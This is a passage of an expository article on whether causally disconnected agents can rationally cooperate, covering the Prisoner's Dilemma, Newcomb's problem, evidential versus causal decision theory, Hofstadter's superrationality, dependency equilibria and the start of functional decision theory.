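# Cooperation between causally disconnected agents and the idea of logical time

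## The Prisoner's Dilemma, repeated games and the causal view of choice

Two agents are causally disconnected when nothing either does can affect the other. Whether such agents can rationally cooperate is a question for decision theory, which studies how an agent should choose, and for game theory, which studies choices whose results depend on what others choose. On the standard account, self-interested agents cooperate when each can reward or punish the other, or when an outside power holds them to an agreement. Causally disconnected agents have neither option. Several newer theories hold that they can still rationally cooperate if they reason alike or can predict each other. Some of this work orders computations by "logical time", in which one computation is later than another if it depends on the other's result. The step at which each theory departs from the standard account is easiest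 to see in a small game, the Prisoner's Dilemma.

### Agents out of each other's reach

The simplest case is the Prisoner's Dilemma, in which the police hold two suspects in separate cells and each must decide whether to confess before learning what the other has done. The suspects are cut off from each other only while they choose, when neither can influence the other's decision. They may have exchanged promises before the arrest, they may take revenge after their release, and each one's confession eventually changes the other's sentence.

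Astronomical distance separates agents far more thoroughly. Space is expanding, and in the most widely accepted cosmological model the expansion is speeding up, so light that leaves Earth today will never reach galaxies beyond a certain distance. Ord (2021), in *The Edges of Our Universe*, puts that limit at 16.5 billion light years and calculates that humanity could ever affect less than 5% of the galaxies it can now observe. Places more than 62.9 billion light years apart can never affect each other, no matter how early in the universe's history a signal sets out. These are present-day distances, and Ord warns that the limits might not hold if the model is wrong. Some cosmological theories go further. *Eternal inflation, black holes, and the future of civilizations* describes regions, each containing infinitely many galaxies, between which no signal can pass.

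Civilisations too far apart to affect each other may still have something to cooperate about, because agents can care about what happens in places they cannot reach. Treutlein (2023), in *Modeling evidential cooperation in large worlds*, considers agents who pursue different goals in different parts of a large universe. If effort spent on one goal in one place brings diminishing returns, both sides may do better when each spends some of its effort on the other's goal. In Treutlein's analysis, they face a collective prisoner's dilemma because they cannot talk and nobody can enforce a bargain between them.

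Causally disconnected agents may still have much in common, including a past. *The Shared Causal Pasts and Futures of Cosmological Events* (2013) gives conditions under which two events share no causal future although their pasts overlapped after the Big Bang. For example, by Ord's figures, two galaxies 80 billion light years apart can never affect each other, but light from the earliest times has by now covered 46.4 billion light years, so something midway between them could already have influenced both.

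Causally disconnected agents may also reason in the same way, even without a common past. In *Functional Decision Theory*, Yudkowsky and Soares (2017) imagine two working calculators on different sides of the universe, one made by humans and the other by aliens. Anyone who sees one calculator return 7336 for 6288 + 1048 can be fairly sure that the other returns the same answer for that sum, though neither affects the other. Two species might likewise arrive independently at the same decision theory. Most arguments for cooperation without contact start from a similarity like this.

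### The one-shot game

Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher, who worked with the RAND Corporation, usually get the credit for discovering the Prisoner's Dilemma in 1950. The mathematician Albert Tucker added the prison story to make the game easier to follow, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* (1997). Two players, Row and Column, each choose once whether to cooperate (stay silent) or defect (confess), without knowing the other's choice. The numbers below measure how much each player values each outcome, with Row's payoff first.

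| | Column cooperates | Column defects |
|---|---|---|
| Row cooperates | 2, 2 | 0, 3 |
| Row defects | 3, 0 | 1, 1 |

The same encyclopedia entry has a second story that fits these numbers exactly. Bill owns a blue cap and would prefer a red one, while Rose owns a red cap and would prefer a blue one. Suppose each values the cap they have at 1 and the other's cap at 2. Each decides separately whether to hand over their cap. If both do, each ends up with a cap worth 2, and if neither does, each keeps a cap worth 1. If only one does, the other person has both caps, worth 3, and the giver has none. Cooperating means giving up 1 so that the other gains 2.

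If Column cooperates, Row gets 3 by defecting and 2 by cooperating. If Column defects, Row gets 1 by defecting and 0 by cooperating. Defection is better for Row in both cases, so game theorists say it strictly dominates cooperation. The same holds for Column. Two players who follow this argument get 1 each, though they would each get 2 if they both cooperated.

Mutual defection is also the game's only Nash equilibrium, meaning a set of strategies, one for each player, in which no player can gain by changing only their own. A player who switches alone gains 1 if both were cooperating, but loses 1 if both were defecting.

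The argument does not require Row to know Column's payoffs or whether Column is rational. It also does not require the players to be isolated from each other. It would apply equally to two players at the same table if nothing bound them to their promises.

Row's dominance argument works only if the state of the world, here Column's move, does not depend on Row's act. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory* gives the example of a student who reasons that studying is wasted effort whether he is going to pass an exam or fail it, so he had better not study. His argument has the same form as Row's, but the conclusion is silly because studying raises the chance of passing. Column's move does not depend causally on Row's. The main theories of rational choice disagree about whether some other kind of dependence should count.

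### Evidence and causes in expected utility

Both of the established theories tell an agent to choose the act with the highest expected utility: take each state the world might be in, multiply the value of the resulting outcome by a probability, and add up the products. Evidential decision theory (EDT) and causal decision theory (CDT) use different probabilities. Write u(a, s) for the value of doing act a in state s. Summing over all the states s:

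EDT: expected utility of a = Σ P(s | a) · u(a, s)

CDT: expected utility of a = Σ P(a > s) · u(a, s)

P(s | a) is the conditional probability of the state given the act, which is the confidence in s that an agent would have on learning that it had done a. P(a > s) is the probability that the conditional "if the agent were to do a, then s would obtain" is true. If the act has no influence on the state, P(a > s) equals P(s). The philosopher Robert Stalnaker proposed the causal version in a 1972 letter, and Allan Gibbard and William Harper developed it in 1978. On their account, the evidential sum measures how good the news of an act would be, and the causal sum measures how well the act serves the agent's goals.

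Yudkowsky and Soares write the causal term differently, using the "do" operator of the computer scientist Judea Pearl. This operator sets the act to a chosen value in a causal diagram, then updates only what lies downstream of it. The result is the same for the cases here.

In the Prisoner's Dilemma, the causal formula agrees with the dominance argument. Let q be Row's probability that Column cooperates. Row cannot influence Column's choice, so q is the same whichever act Row considers. Cooperating is worth 2q, and defecting is worth 3q + (1 − q) = 2q + 1, so defecting is worth exactly 1 more for every value of q. The evidential formula gives no fixed answer, because the probability that Column cooperates may be higher given that Row cooperates than given that Row defects.

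### Newcomb's problem

The standard test case for the two formulas is Newcomb's problem, which has one chooser and one predictor. Nozick (1969) introduced it to philosophy in *Newcomb's Problem and Two Principles of Choice* and named it after its inventor, the physicist William Newcomb. The chooser faces a transparent box holding $1,000 and an opaque box, and may take either the opaque box alone or both. The predictor has already put $1,000,000 in the opaque box if it predicted that the chooser would take only that box, and has otherwise left it empty. Nozick said only that the prediction is almost certainly correct, but later writers often give a figure. With the 99% that Yudkowsky and Soares use, the formulas give the following results, where q is the chooser's probability that the opaque box is full.

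| | Box full | Box empty | Value under EDT | Value under CDT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Take one box | $1,000,000 | $0 | $990,000 | $1,000,000 × q |
| Take both | $1,001,000 | $1,000 | $11,000 | $1,000,000 × q + $1,000 |

For EDT, taking one box is strong evidence that the box is full, so its value is 0.99 × $1,000,000 = $990,000. Taking both is equally strong evidence that it is empty, so its value is 0.01 × $1,001,000 + 0.99 × $1,000 = $11,000. With these prizes, EDT prefers one box whenever the predictor's accuracy is above 50.05%. For CDT the accuracy is irrelevant, because the choice cannot change whether the money is in the box. Taking both boxes is therefore worth $1,000 more at every value of q.

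One-boxers argue from the results, since people who take one box usually leave with $1,000,000 and people who take both usually leave with $1,000. Causal decision theorists answer that the predictor is rewarding irrationality, and that even a one-boxer who finds the million would have had $1,000 more by taking both. They can grant that a person would gain by becoming a one-boxer, if there is time to do so before the prediction, but they still deny that taking one box is rational after it. This distinction between disposition and act matters a great deal for commitments.

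Some cases also favour the causal side. Suppose that a medical condition causes both an attractive habit and a later illness, and that the habit itself is harmless. On a simple reading, EDT recommends giving up the habit because keeping it would be evidence of the coming illness. This looks like a plain mistake, since giving up the habit would not prevent the illness, and defenders of EDT have to explain why their theory does not recommend it. In a 2020 survey of professional philosophers, reported in the encyclopedia article *Newcomb's problem*, 39.0% took both boxes and 31.2% took one. Functional decision theory, which tells an agent to choose as if setting the output of its own decision procedure, also favours one box, but for different reasons from EDT.

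The contents of the opaque box in Newcomb's problem play the same role as Column's move in the Prisoner's Dilemma. Each determines most of the chooser's payoff and may correlate with the choice, but the chooser cannot influence it. A causal decision theorist takes both boxes in Newcomb's problem and defects in the Prisoner's Dilemma for the same reason.

### Cooperation through repetition

An agent who follows CDT may still have good grounds to cooperate if the same two players meet repeatedly and each sees what the other did in earlier rounds.

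If the players play another round with probability p after every round, then round t takes place with probability p^t, counting from t = 0. Multiplying these probabilities by 1 − p makes them add up to 1, so each round's payoff is given the weight p^t(1 − p), and a player who gets 2 in every round has a total of 2. With p = 0.9, the first three weights are 0.1, 0.09 and 0.081. The weight of round t is also the probability that round t is the last.

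The same weights describe an endless game whose players value each round p times as much as the one before. Kovarik, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2024), in *Recursive Joint Simulation in Games*, call this game strategically equivalent to the one of random length, because any pair of strategies gives the same expected payoffs in both. The course of play can still differ, since a game of random length may stop after one round.

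Now let both players follow a strategy that game theorists call grim trigger: cooperate until the other player defects, and from then on always defect. If neither departs from it, they cooperate in every round and each gets 2. A player who defects in round 0 gets 3 in that round. The other player then defects in every later round, and the best reply to that is to defect too, for a payoff of 1 each time. Round 0 has weight 1 − p and all the later rounds together have weight p, so the defector's total is 3(1 − p) + p, or 3 − 2p. Defecting does not pay if

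2 ≥ 3(1 − p) + p, which means p ≥ 1/2.

Waiting until a later round to defect does not help, because the future looks the same from every round the players reach. A defector gains 1 at once and then loses 1 in each round that follows. The expected number of further rounds is p/(1 − p), which is one at p = 1/2, so the gain and the expected loss cancel. At p = 0.9 a defector gets 1.2 instead of 2. At p = 0.2 a defector gets 2.6, so the threat of punishment is too weak to sustain cooperation.

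Repetition makes cooperation possible but does not guarantee it. Grim trigger is a Nash equilibrium whenever p is at least 1/2, but both players always defecting is also an equilibrium, for any p. By the folk theorem, almost any outcome that gives each player more than the others can hold them to can also be an equilibrium outcome.

### When the players know the last round

The result depends on the players never knowing for sure that a round is the last. Suppose they know that they will play exactly 100 rounds. In round 100, their choices can't affect any later round, so both defect, as they would in the one-shot game. In round 99, both know they will defect in the next round whatever they do now, so they gain nothing by cooperating and defect again. The same reasoning, called backward induction, applies to every earlier round, back to the first. Swistak (2025), in *Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma*,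 notes that a finite game whose length is common knowledge has a single inefficient equilibrium, like the one-shot game.

Even if the players don't know exactly when the game will end, the same reasoning can start from an upper limit on the number of rounds, provided both know the limit and each knows that the other knows it. With a constant p, the argument doesn't apply because there is no such limit. The chance of another round is still p however long they have played.

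Real players do not behave this way. When Flood and Dresher had two colleagues play the game 100 times in a row, the pair did not settle into constant defection. John Nash, commenting on a draft of their report, thought it unrealistic to expect people to reason backward through a hundred moves. He also described grim trigger and observed that it is an equilibrium when the number of rounds is indefinite. The argument for constant defection also has a theoretical weakness, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on the dilemma explains. It requires each player to be certain, even after ninety rounds of unbroken cooperation, that the other is about to defect. A slight doubt about the other's rationality can be enough to make cooperation worthwhile until close to the end.

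Even on a generous reading, those doubts don't change the mechanism. In every version, a player cooperates now because the other will see the move and respond in a way that affects what the first player gets later. Each of these steps is causal, which is why CDT can endorse grim trigger in a long game while rejecting cooperation in a single one. Civilisations beyond each other's horizon can't influence each other in this way. Neither can observe a defection, so neither can punish one, and a threat to punish would never arrive. Prisoners in sealed rooms are in the same position unless they expect to meet again, in which case they are playing a longer game than the payoff table shows.

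*Anthropic decision theory* (2011) concludes that distinct agents who do not interact will not cooperate if they follow causal decision theory, since their decisions have no causal connection. But it allows that two evidential reasoners could cooperate if they believed they were likely to reach the same decision. The case for cooperation then depends on what could justify that belief about someone the agent will never observe, and on whether a correlation that the agent does not cause is a good reason to act.

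## Superrationality and cooperation with a similar player

An agent can have reason to expect a stranger to choose as it does if both are working out the same problem in the same way. In *Metamagical Themas*, Hofstadter (1985) used this expectation to argue for cooperating in the one-shot Prisoner's Dilemma. The book reprints his 1983 *Scientific American* columns, in which he called players "superrational" if they reason alike and take this into account when they choose.

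### Hofstadter's argument

Hofstadter's model is arithmetic. A schoolgirl in New Hampshire and a schoolboy in California who divide 507 by 13 will both get 39, although neither influences the other. If she first writes 49 and then corrects it, she should also revise her belief about what he wrote, but nothing on his paper changes. Hofstadter thinks that a choice made purely by reasoning works the same way. With the payoffs used here, his argument has five steps:

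1. The players face the same situation, and both know it.
2. Each decides by reasoning alone, and valid reasoning leads everyone in the same situation to the same answer.
3. Each knows that the other decides in this way, knows that the other knows it, and so on.
4. Therefore either both will cooperate or both will defect.
5. Each gets 2 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect, so each should cooperate.

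A player who plans to defect because the other will surely cooperate has overlooked that the other can have the same thought.

A causal decision theorist can accept the first four steps and still defect. If defection is rational, both players will defect, and so will still choose alike. Spohn (2007), in *Dependency Equilibria*, raises this objection to a closely related argument, the "mirror principle", on which people in the same decision situation act the same way. He agrees that cooperation can be rational but finds the argument too quick, because mutual defection also satisfies the principle. The argument lacks a theory of rational choice that explains why a player should compare the two outcomes in which everyone acts alike.

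### The poll of twenty friends

Hofstadter tried the dilemma on twenty friends. He sent them all the same letter, and each had to phone in one choice, C (cooperate) or D (defect), which counted as a move against each of the other nineteen. In each pairing, two cooperators got $3 each and two defectors got $1 each, while a lone defector got $5 and a lone cooperator got nothing. He asked the friends to make as much money for themselves as they could, without caring whether others made more, and not to consult anyone. He pointed out that each would get $57 if everyone cooperated and $19 if everyone defected. In a postscript, he invited them to imagine that all the others had already sent in their answers.

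Fourteen defected and six cooperated, so each defector got $43 and each cooperator $15. A cooperator would have got $39 by defecting instead. One defector, Sidney Nagel, said that he had wanted to cooperate but could not justify it, since his choice would not affect anyone else's. Another, Scott Buresh, treated himself as typical. He was inclined to cooperate about a third of the time, so he predicted that about a third of the others would cooperate, and he defected because that paid better against such a group. Hofstadter thought Buresh had failed to consider that others would make the same calculation. The cooperators whose reasons Hofstadter reports did not use his argument either. One didn't want to appear in an international journal as a defector, and another tossed a coin.

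The argument applies only to players who meet its premises, so the poll can't show whether it is sound. Hofstadter's letter described the friends as about equally bright, but he later wished he had stressed that everyone would decide by reason alone. The results do show that it is risky to assume those premises hold, even among clever people who had read the same letter.

The mathematician Bob Wolf, who argued for defection, invented a game that shows this risk more clearly. Twenty people sit in separate cubicles, each with a button. Anyone who pushes gets $100. If nobody pushes, everyone gets $1,000, but if anyone does, those who refrained get nothing. Refraining is better on average as long as each of the others has less than about an 11% chance of pushing. Hofstadter would refrain without hesitation, but he saw a danger in what he called "reverberant doubt", in which the players' similarity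 spreads distrust instead of supporting cooperation. A player who notices himself hesitating slightly must suppose that the others are hesitating too, which gives him a stronger reason to hesitate, and they will realise this as well.

### When players who reason alike should randomise

Players who reason alike should arrive at the same rule for choosing, and that rule may involve chance. In the Prisoner's Dilemma used here, chance doesn't help. If both players cooperate with probability p, each can expect

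2p² + 3p(1 − p) + (1 − p)² = 1 + p,

which is highest when p = 1. If a lone defector got 7 instead of 3, however, each would do best to cooperate with probability 5/8, for an expected payoff of about 2.56.

In Hofstadter's "Platonia Dilemma", a trillionaire writes to twenty leading rational thinkers, who can't contact each other, and offers a billion dollars to anyone who replies, provided that exactly one of them does. If all reply or none do, nobody wins, so their only hope is to randomise. The best common rule is to roll a twenty-sided die and reply only if one particular face comes up. The chance that exactly one person replies is then (19/20)^19, or about 38%, which gives each player a chance of just under 2%.

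A player whose die comes up wrong seems to have no reason to stay silent, since silence can't win. Hofstadter answers that a person who would reply anyway never really decided to obey the die. A causal decision theorist won't be persuaded, because the player can't affect the other nineteen decisions, so replying after a bad roll loses nothing and might win a billion dollars. The superrational solution works only if players stick to a policy, a rule covering every result of the roll, even when they are tempted to drop it after seeing the result.

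Hofstadter also ran a real lottery of this kind. Readers could claim any number of entries on a single postcard, and the prize was $1,000,000 divided by the total number of entries. He guessed that about 10,000 people had read the column carefully. They would have done best if each had rolled a die with about 6,667 faces and claimed one entry only if a chosen face came up, for an expected prize of nearly $520,000. Instead, he received more than 2,000 postcards and letters. Over 1,100 of them claimed one entry, but 14 claimed a googolplex and other readers competed to define still larger numbers, so the prize was effectively zero.

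### The dilemma as a Newcomb problem

Steven Brams in 1975 and David Lewis in 1979 argued that the Prisoner's Dilemma and Newcomb's problem have the same structure. With the payoffs used here, Row can take a sure 1 by defecting or leave it by cooperating. Row also receives 2 if Column cooperates, whatever Row does. The sure 1 corresponds to the $1,000 in the transparent box and the 2 to the $1,000,000 that may be in the opaque box, so defecting corresponds to taking both boxes.

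In Newcomb's problem, a prediction determines what is in the opaque box, while in the prisoner's dilemma, the other player's choice determines whether Row gets the 2. Lewis argued that this difference is inessential, because all Newcomb's problem requires is that some process that tends to agree with the chooser's decision determines whether the money is there. That process could be a replica of the chooser facing the same choice. It makes no difference whether anyone reads a prediction off the replica, or whether the replica chooses before or after the original. Brams described the dilemma as a symmetric version of Newcomb's problem in which each player is both a chooser and a predictor.

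The equivalence does not settle what to do. Lewis, a causal decision theorist, would defect even against a replica. But someone who takes one box because the choice is evidence of a full box needs a special reason to defect against a player whose choice matches theirs as reliably as the predictor's forecast does.

### How much similarity is enough

For an evidential decision theorist, the required similarity follows from the payoffs. Write P(C | C) for the probability that Column cooperates given that Row does, and P(C | D) for the probability that Column cooperates given that Row defects. Cooperating is worth 2 · P(C | C) to Row, and defecting is worth 1 + 2 · P(C | D). Cooperating is better if

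P(C | C) − P(C | D) > 1/2.

For cooperation to have the higher expected payoff, Row's confidence that Column cooperates must therefore be more than 50 percentage points higher if Row cooperates than if Row defects. How likely Column must be to copy Row's choice depends on what Column does when it doesn't copy. If Column copies with probability r and otherwise defects, P(C | D) is zero, and r must be above 1/2. If Column instead does the opposite of Row whenever it doesn't copy, the difference is r − (1 − r), and r must be above 3/4.

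| Probability of matching | Value of cooperating | Value of defecting if a non-matching player defects | Value of defecting if a non-matching player does the opposite |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 0.8 | 1 | 2.2 |
| 0.6 | 1.2 | 1 | 1.8 |
| 0.8 | 1.6 | 1 | 1.4 |

The 3/4 threshold comes from the same formula that applies to predictors. If the sure prize is m and the uncertain one is M, EDT recommends leaving the sure prize when the predictor's accuracy exceeds 1/2 + m/(2M). This threshold is 50.05% for Newcomb's prizes and 75% for the dilemma's prizes of 1 and 2. Cooperating with a similar player therefore requires a much stronger correlation than the usual Newcomb problem does, because the sure prize is half the size of the uncertain one instead of a thousandth.

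Agreement rate alone is a poor measure of how similar two players are. Two people who independently defect 95% of the time will agree in about 90% of cases, even though neither one's choice gives any information about the other's. Agreement supports cooperation only if it is more frequent than the players' separate habits would produce.

The same calculation applies to Hofstadter's poll. Suppose a friend thought that each of the others would make the same choice as the friend with probability s, and would otherwise cooperate with probability q. With the poll's payoffs, cooperating is better if s exceeds (1 + q)/(3 + q), which lies between 1/3 and 1/2. So the friend did not need to be certain that everyone would think alike to have a case for cooperating.

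### Equilibria with dependent choices

These sums take one player's beliefs as given. Analyzing the whole game also requires working out which beliefs and choices are consistent across all players. In a Nash equilibrium, each player treats the others' choices as independent of their own. In Robert Aumann's correlated equilibrium, a mediator draws a combination of moves at random and tells each player their part, and nobody can gain by disobeying. But a player who disobeys still expects the others to follow their instructions. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, a player told to cooperate therefore always gains 1 by defecting, so mutual defection is the only correlated equilibrium.

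Spohn's dependency equilibrium, which he introduced in *Dependency Equilibria and the Causal Structure of Decision and Game Situations* (2003), changes what players compare. It is a joint probability distribution p over both players' acts. Every act a that has a positive probability must satisfy

Σ p(b | a) · u(a, b) ≥ Σ p(b | a′) · u(a′, b)

for each alternative a′, where both sums run over the other player's acts b. Each player thus considers what the other would probably do given each of their own acts, as EDT requires. If an act has zero probability, the conditional probabilities are undefined, so Spohn works with distributions that give every act some small probability and takes the limit as they approach p.

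Spohn applies the definition to the payoffs used here. Mutual cooperation qualifies as an equilibrium. Suppose that both players almost certainly cooperate, but that if either defected, the other would almost certainly defect too. Then cooperating is worth about 2 and defecting about 1. Mutual defection also qualifies, as does every other Nash equilibrium of a two-player game. A family of equilibria lies between mutual cooperation and mutual defection. In these, each player cooperates with probability x, P(C | C) is (1 + x)/2 and P(C | D) is x/2. The two conditional probabilities always differ by 1/2, so both acts are worth 1 + x.

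A dependency equilibrium shows that cooperation can fit a consistent set of beliefs, but it doesn't show that players should hold those beliefs. Some of the equilibria are bad. Spohn, Radzvilas and Rothfus, in *Dependency Equilibria*, consider a game in which two players get 2 each if both choose the first option, 1 each if both choose the second, and nothing if they differ. If each is convinced that the other will do the opposite of whatever they do themselves, both expect nothing from either option and have no reason to change. They also prove that any combination of acts at least as good for everyone as some dependency equilibrium is itself one. To make cooperation rationally required in the dilemma, they would need a further rule that players select an equilibrium that can't be improved for everyone.

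In *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?*, Kundu, Tewolde and colleagues (2026) devised a model to describe how language models respond to reported similarity scores. It fixes the degree of dependence between players' choices in advance and covers symmetric games, in which all players have the same options and payoffs. Suppose everyone plays a strategy s, and one player considers switching to s′. That player assumes that each of the others will make the same switch with probability b and otherwise stay with s. If no switch would raise that player's expected payoff, s is a b-similarity equilibrium. This is a Nash equilibrium in which all players use the same strategy when b = 0, and the common strategy that is best for everyone when b = 1.

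In the Prisoner's Dilemma, a player who abandons mutual cooperation expects 3(1 − b) + b, where b is the probability of being copied. This is no more than the 2 from continuing to cooperate if b is at least 1/2. A player who abandons mutual defection expects 2b, which is more than the 1 from continuing to defect if b is above 1/2. So mutual cooperation is the only equilibrium when b is above 1/2, and mutual defection is the only one when b is below 1/2. The condition for mutual cooperation is the same as for grim trigger, with b in place of the probability of another round.

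Kundu and colleagues also prove a general bound. If all n players have the same similarity b to each other, each one's payoff in equilibrium satisfies

u(s, …, s) ≥ u(s′, …, s′) − R · (1 − b^(n − 1))

for any other common strategy s′, where R is the difference between the player's best and worst possible payoffs. The reason is that all the others would follow a switch to s′ with probability b^(n − 1), and in every other case the player would fall short of the common payoff by at most R. Since the switch can't be profitable in equilibrium, the equilibrium can't be much worse than s′. The guarantee weakens quickly as the group grows. With b = 0.9, it allows a shortfall of 10% of R for two players but about 86% for twenty.

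Some games have no b-similarity equilibrium for any b strictly between 0 and 1. One example from the same paper resembles rock, paper, scissors, except that players get 1 each for choosing the same option, and otherwise the winner gets 2 and the loser gets −2. A player who switches from any single option to the one that beats it expects 2(1 − b) + b, which is more than the 1 they would get by staying. Randomising is not stable either, because a player who settles on one option expects to match the other player more often.

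The Traveler's Dilemma has a similar gap. Two players each name a whole-number price from 2 to 5. If the prices are equal, both players get that price. Otherwise, the player who named the lower price gets that price plus 2, and the other gets the lower price minus 2. If b is between 2/5 and 1/2, both players want to undercut any shared price above 2 by 1, but at 2 they would rather switch to 5. The players are then similar enough to leave the worst shared price, 2, but not similar enough to stay at the best, 5.

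This model takes the value of b as given. (Oesterheld and colleagues have studied a related game in which players choose policies that respond to a score of how much they differ.) The agents in *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues, 2025) instead infer how similar they are. An ordinary learning agent predicts how the world will respond to its acts but does not predict its own behaviour. An embedded agent has beliefs about whole "universes", which include its own behaviour and everyone else's. Its act is therefore evidence about which universe it is in, and so about what similar agents are doing at the same moment. No simultaneous move influences another in any of these universes, so the dependence is entirely in the agent's beliefs.

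Meulemans and colleagues define a subjective embedded equilibrium by two conditions. Each agent's policy must be the best one by its own beliefs, including its beliefs about what the others would do given each of its acts. These beliefs must also correctly predict how play actually goes, though they can be wrong about acts that nobody takes. Two copies who each believe that the other will cooperate if and only if they do can therefore cooperate in a subjective embedded equilibrium, because nothing that happens contradicts their beliefs. An embedded equilibrium instead uses the agents' true similarities and a shared method for judging what would happen if one of them acted differently.

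One of their examples shows how agents might arrive at such beliefs. Two identical agents play the dilemma repeatedly but care only about the current round, so punishment plays no role. Each gives probability α to the other being its copy, and 1 − α to the other having an independently drawn policy. If α is at most 1/2, they start by defecting. While both keep defecting, the odds that the other is a copy are α to (1 − α)m, where m is the probability that an independently drawn policy would have defected in every round so far. The agents switch to cooperation once a copy is more likely than not, which happens when α > m/(1 + m). With α = 0.2, m has to fall below 0.25. If m never falls far enough, they defect forever, which is also an equilibrium.

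Causally disconnected agents can't gather this kind of evidence, so their decision depends on their starting belief. Meulemans and colleagues argue that a preference for simple hypotheses favours a high α, because a universe with two identical agents takes roughly half as much information to describe as one with two different agents of similar complexity. This is a reason to take copies seriously, but an agent with a different starting belief could defect without ever making a false prediction about what happens.

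### Players in unequal positions

Hofstadter's argument depends on symmetry. If the players have different options or goals, "do the same as the other" may have no clear meaning, and then neither does "the best common choice". The distant civilisations Treutlein considers have different goals, so they would rarely be in symmetric positions.

Dependency equilibria don't require symmetry, but they can leave many outcomes possible. Spohn and colleagues discuss a small version of the ultimatum game. One player proposes to split $4 either 3 to 1 in their own favour or 2 to 2, and the other accepts or rejects, with rejection leaving both with nothing. Accepting the unequal split is a dependency equilibrium. So is accepting the equal one, if the proposer believes that an unequal offer would probably go with a rejection. With more possible splits, every division of the money is an equilibrium, so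 the concept allows a fair split but gives the players no reason to choose it.

The economist John Roemer tries to define "doing the same" for unequal players. In his Kantian equilibrium, no player would like everyone to change their behaviour in the same way. But "the same way" can mean that everyone scales their effort by the same factor or that everyone adds the same amount, and the two versions can favour different people. Spohn and colleagues treat Kantian equilibrium as a special case of dependency equilibrium, and they don't think it needs the moral basis Roemer gives it.

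Suppose two players contribute x and y to a joint project, and each receives x + y. The effort subtracts x² from the first player's payoff and 4y² from that of the second, who finds the work harder.

| Rule | Contributions | First player's payoff | Second player's payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each changes only their own contribution (Nash) | 0.5 and 0.125 | 0.375 | 0.5625 |
| All scale by the same factor | 0.75 and 0.375 | 0.5625 | 0.5625 |
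| All add the same amount | 1 and 0.25 | 0.25 | 1 |

Scaling gives the whole gain to the first player and leaves the second no better or worse off. Adding equal amounts helps the second player at the first one's expense, and leaves the first with no more than they could get if the second contributed nothing. Unequal players may agree that they should act alike but disagree about which changes count as alike. Similar reasoning can solve this only if it also leads them to agree on which changes those are.

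### Correlation without influence

A causal decision theorist objects that even when two players are perfectly symmetric, neither player's choice influences the other's, so defection still dominates. Kundu and colleagues acknowledge that someone who regards similarity as mere correlation will defect at any value of b, so their concept requires at least some sympathy with evidential reasoning.

Hofstadter responds to the charge that superrational players believe in magic by imagining a pile of sealed envelopes that contain the other players' answers. A player who changes their mind does not alter the contents, but should revise their beliefs about them. This rebuts the charge but does not answer the causal theorist, who can agree about the beliefs and still point out that defecting adds 1 to the player's payoff whatever the envelopes contain.

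Spohn offers a more ambitious reply, which aims to justify cooperation in causal terms. The philosopher Hans Reichenbach held that a correlation between two events indicates either that one influences the other or that they have a common cause. So players may believe that their choices are correlated without believing that either influences the other. *From Nash to Dependency Equilibria* makes the same point by distinguishing actions from decisions. The game's definition requires the players' actions to be causally independent, but not their decisions.

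Causal theorists answer that the chooser should ignore any common cause, because they treat a choice as an intervention that cuts the act off from its earlier causes. Spohn and colleagues respond that people act because of their beliefs and desires, and that a decision theory must treat them as doing so. Two people's beliefs and desires can have a shared history. The prisoners in the original story, for example, may have had a long criminal career together, and may still think alike after the police separate them.

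This gives the correlation a causal explanation, but it doesn't fully explain why Row should respect it. Spohn says that the players are free either to break the link and defect, or to maintain it, in which case they can justify cooperating. If Row can break it at the moment of choice without changing Column's decision, the causal theorist will ask why Row shouldn't do so and gain 1. Spohn only outlines his answer, which is based on a "reflexive" decision theory, in which agents include their own decision situations in their model of the world.

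The philosopher Arif Ahmed defends evidential reasoning more directly. According to Meulemans and colleagues, he constructs cases in which CDT, unlike EDT, leads to choices that are inconsistent over time. These cases challenge CDT as a whole, but they don't remove the intuition behind the envelopes. A causal theorist may prefer to accept some inconsistency, or to repair the theory, rather than cooperate.

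### What a player learns from its own motives

Another objection accepts EDT but denies that it recommends cooperation. If two players are similar because they have similar motives, a player who knows its own motives already has the relevant evidence about the other player, and its act adds no more. Ellery Eells developed this argument about Newcomb's problem in 1982. The argument also explains why EDT need not tell someone to give up a harmless habit that shares a cause with an illness. A person who already feels the craving that the shared cause produces learns nothing more about their health by giving in to it.

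A numerical example illustrates the objection. Suppose that both players have the same temperament, which is equally likely to be trusting or suspicious. Given their temperament, they choose independently, each cooperating with probability 0.9 if trusting and 0.1 if suspicious. A player who doesn't know its temperament should think that the other will cooperate with probability 0.82 if it cooperates itself, and 0.18 if it defects. Cooperating is then worth 1.64 and defecting 1.36, so EDT recommends cooperation. Now suppose the player discovers that it is trusting. The other will cooperate with probability 0.9 either way, so cooperating is worth 1.8 and defecting 2.8. If it discovers that it is suspicious, cooperating is worth 0.2 and defecting 1.2, so defecting is better by 1 in both cases.

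Spohn and colleagues accept that players are aware of their own states of mind. Their more detailed definition of equilibrium compares whole states of mind, each with the act it rationally leads to, by how well players in that state can expect to do. Players in cooperative states can expect to do better than players in other states. But this comparison evaluates dispositions, so causal theorists can treat cooperation as they treat one-boxing and say that the disposition may be worth having even though the act is not rational.

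The objection is much weaker when the players are exact copies. The players in the example share a temperament but make their final choices separately, whereas copies in identical circumstances also share the final steps of their deliberation. A copy that knows all its motives but hasn't finished deliberating still doesn't know what it will conclude, and the other copy will reach the same conclusion. Cooperating is therefore still worth 2 and defecting 1. Self-knowledge may remove most of the correlation between two people with similar upbringings, but it need not remove any between two runs of the same program.

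Agents that reason alike may make matching choices even without a common cause. Yudkowsky and Soares imagine human and alien calculators that agree because of the calculation itself, which neither Reichenbach's principle nor a diagram of physical causes represents.

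## Functional decision theory and the shared procedure

Yudkowsky and Soares proposed functional decision theory (FDT), in which an agent treats its decision as the output of a mathematical function. FDT adds this function to the causal diagram, which would otherwise leave it out. The agent asks which output would have the best results, given that the same output appears wherever something computes or predicts the function. In a Prisoner's Dilemma against a twin, it asks what decision their shared reasoning should produce.

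### Dependence on a shared calculation

Yudkowsky and Soares say that when two physical systems compute the same function, the behaviour of each "subjunctively depends" on that function, which is a logical dependence. In their example, two calculators both show 7336 because that is the sum of 6288 and 1048. A cosmic ray could make one calculator give the wrong answer, which makes the agreement less certain but does not remove the reason for it. Yudkowsky and Soares take no position on whether functions exist in their own right. They find it easier to describe both calculators as depending on a function than as depending on each other.

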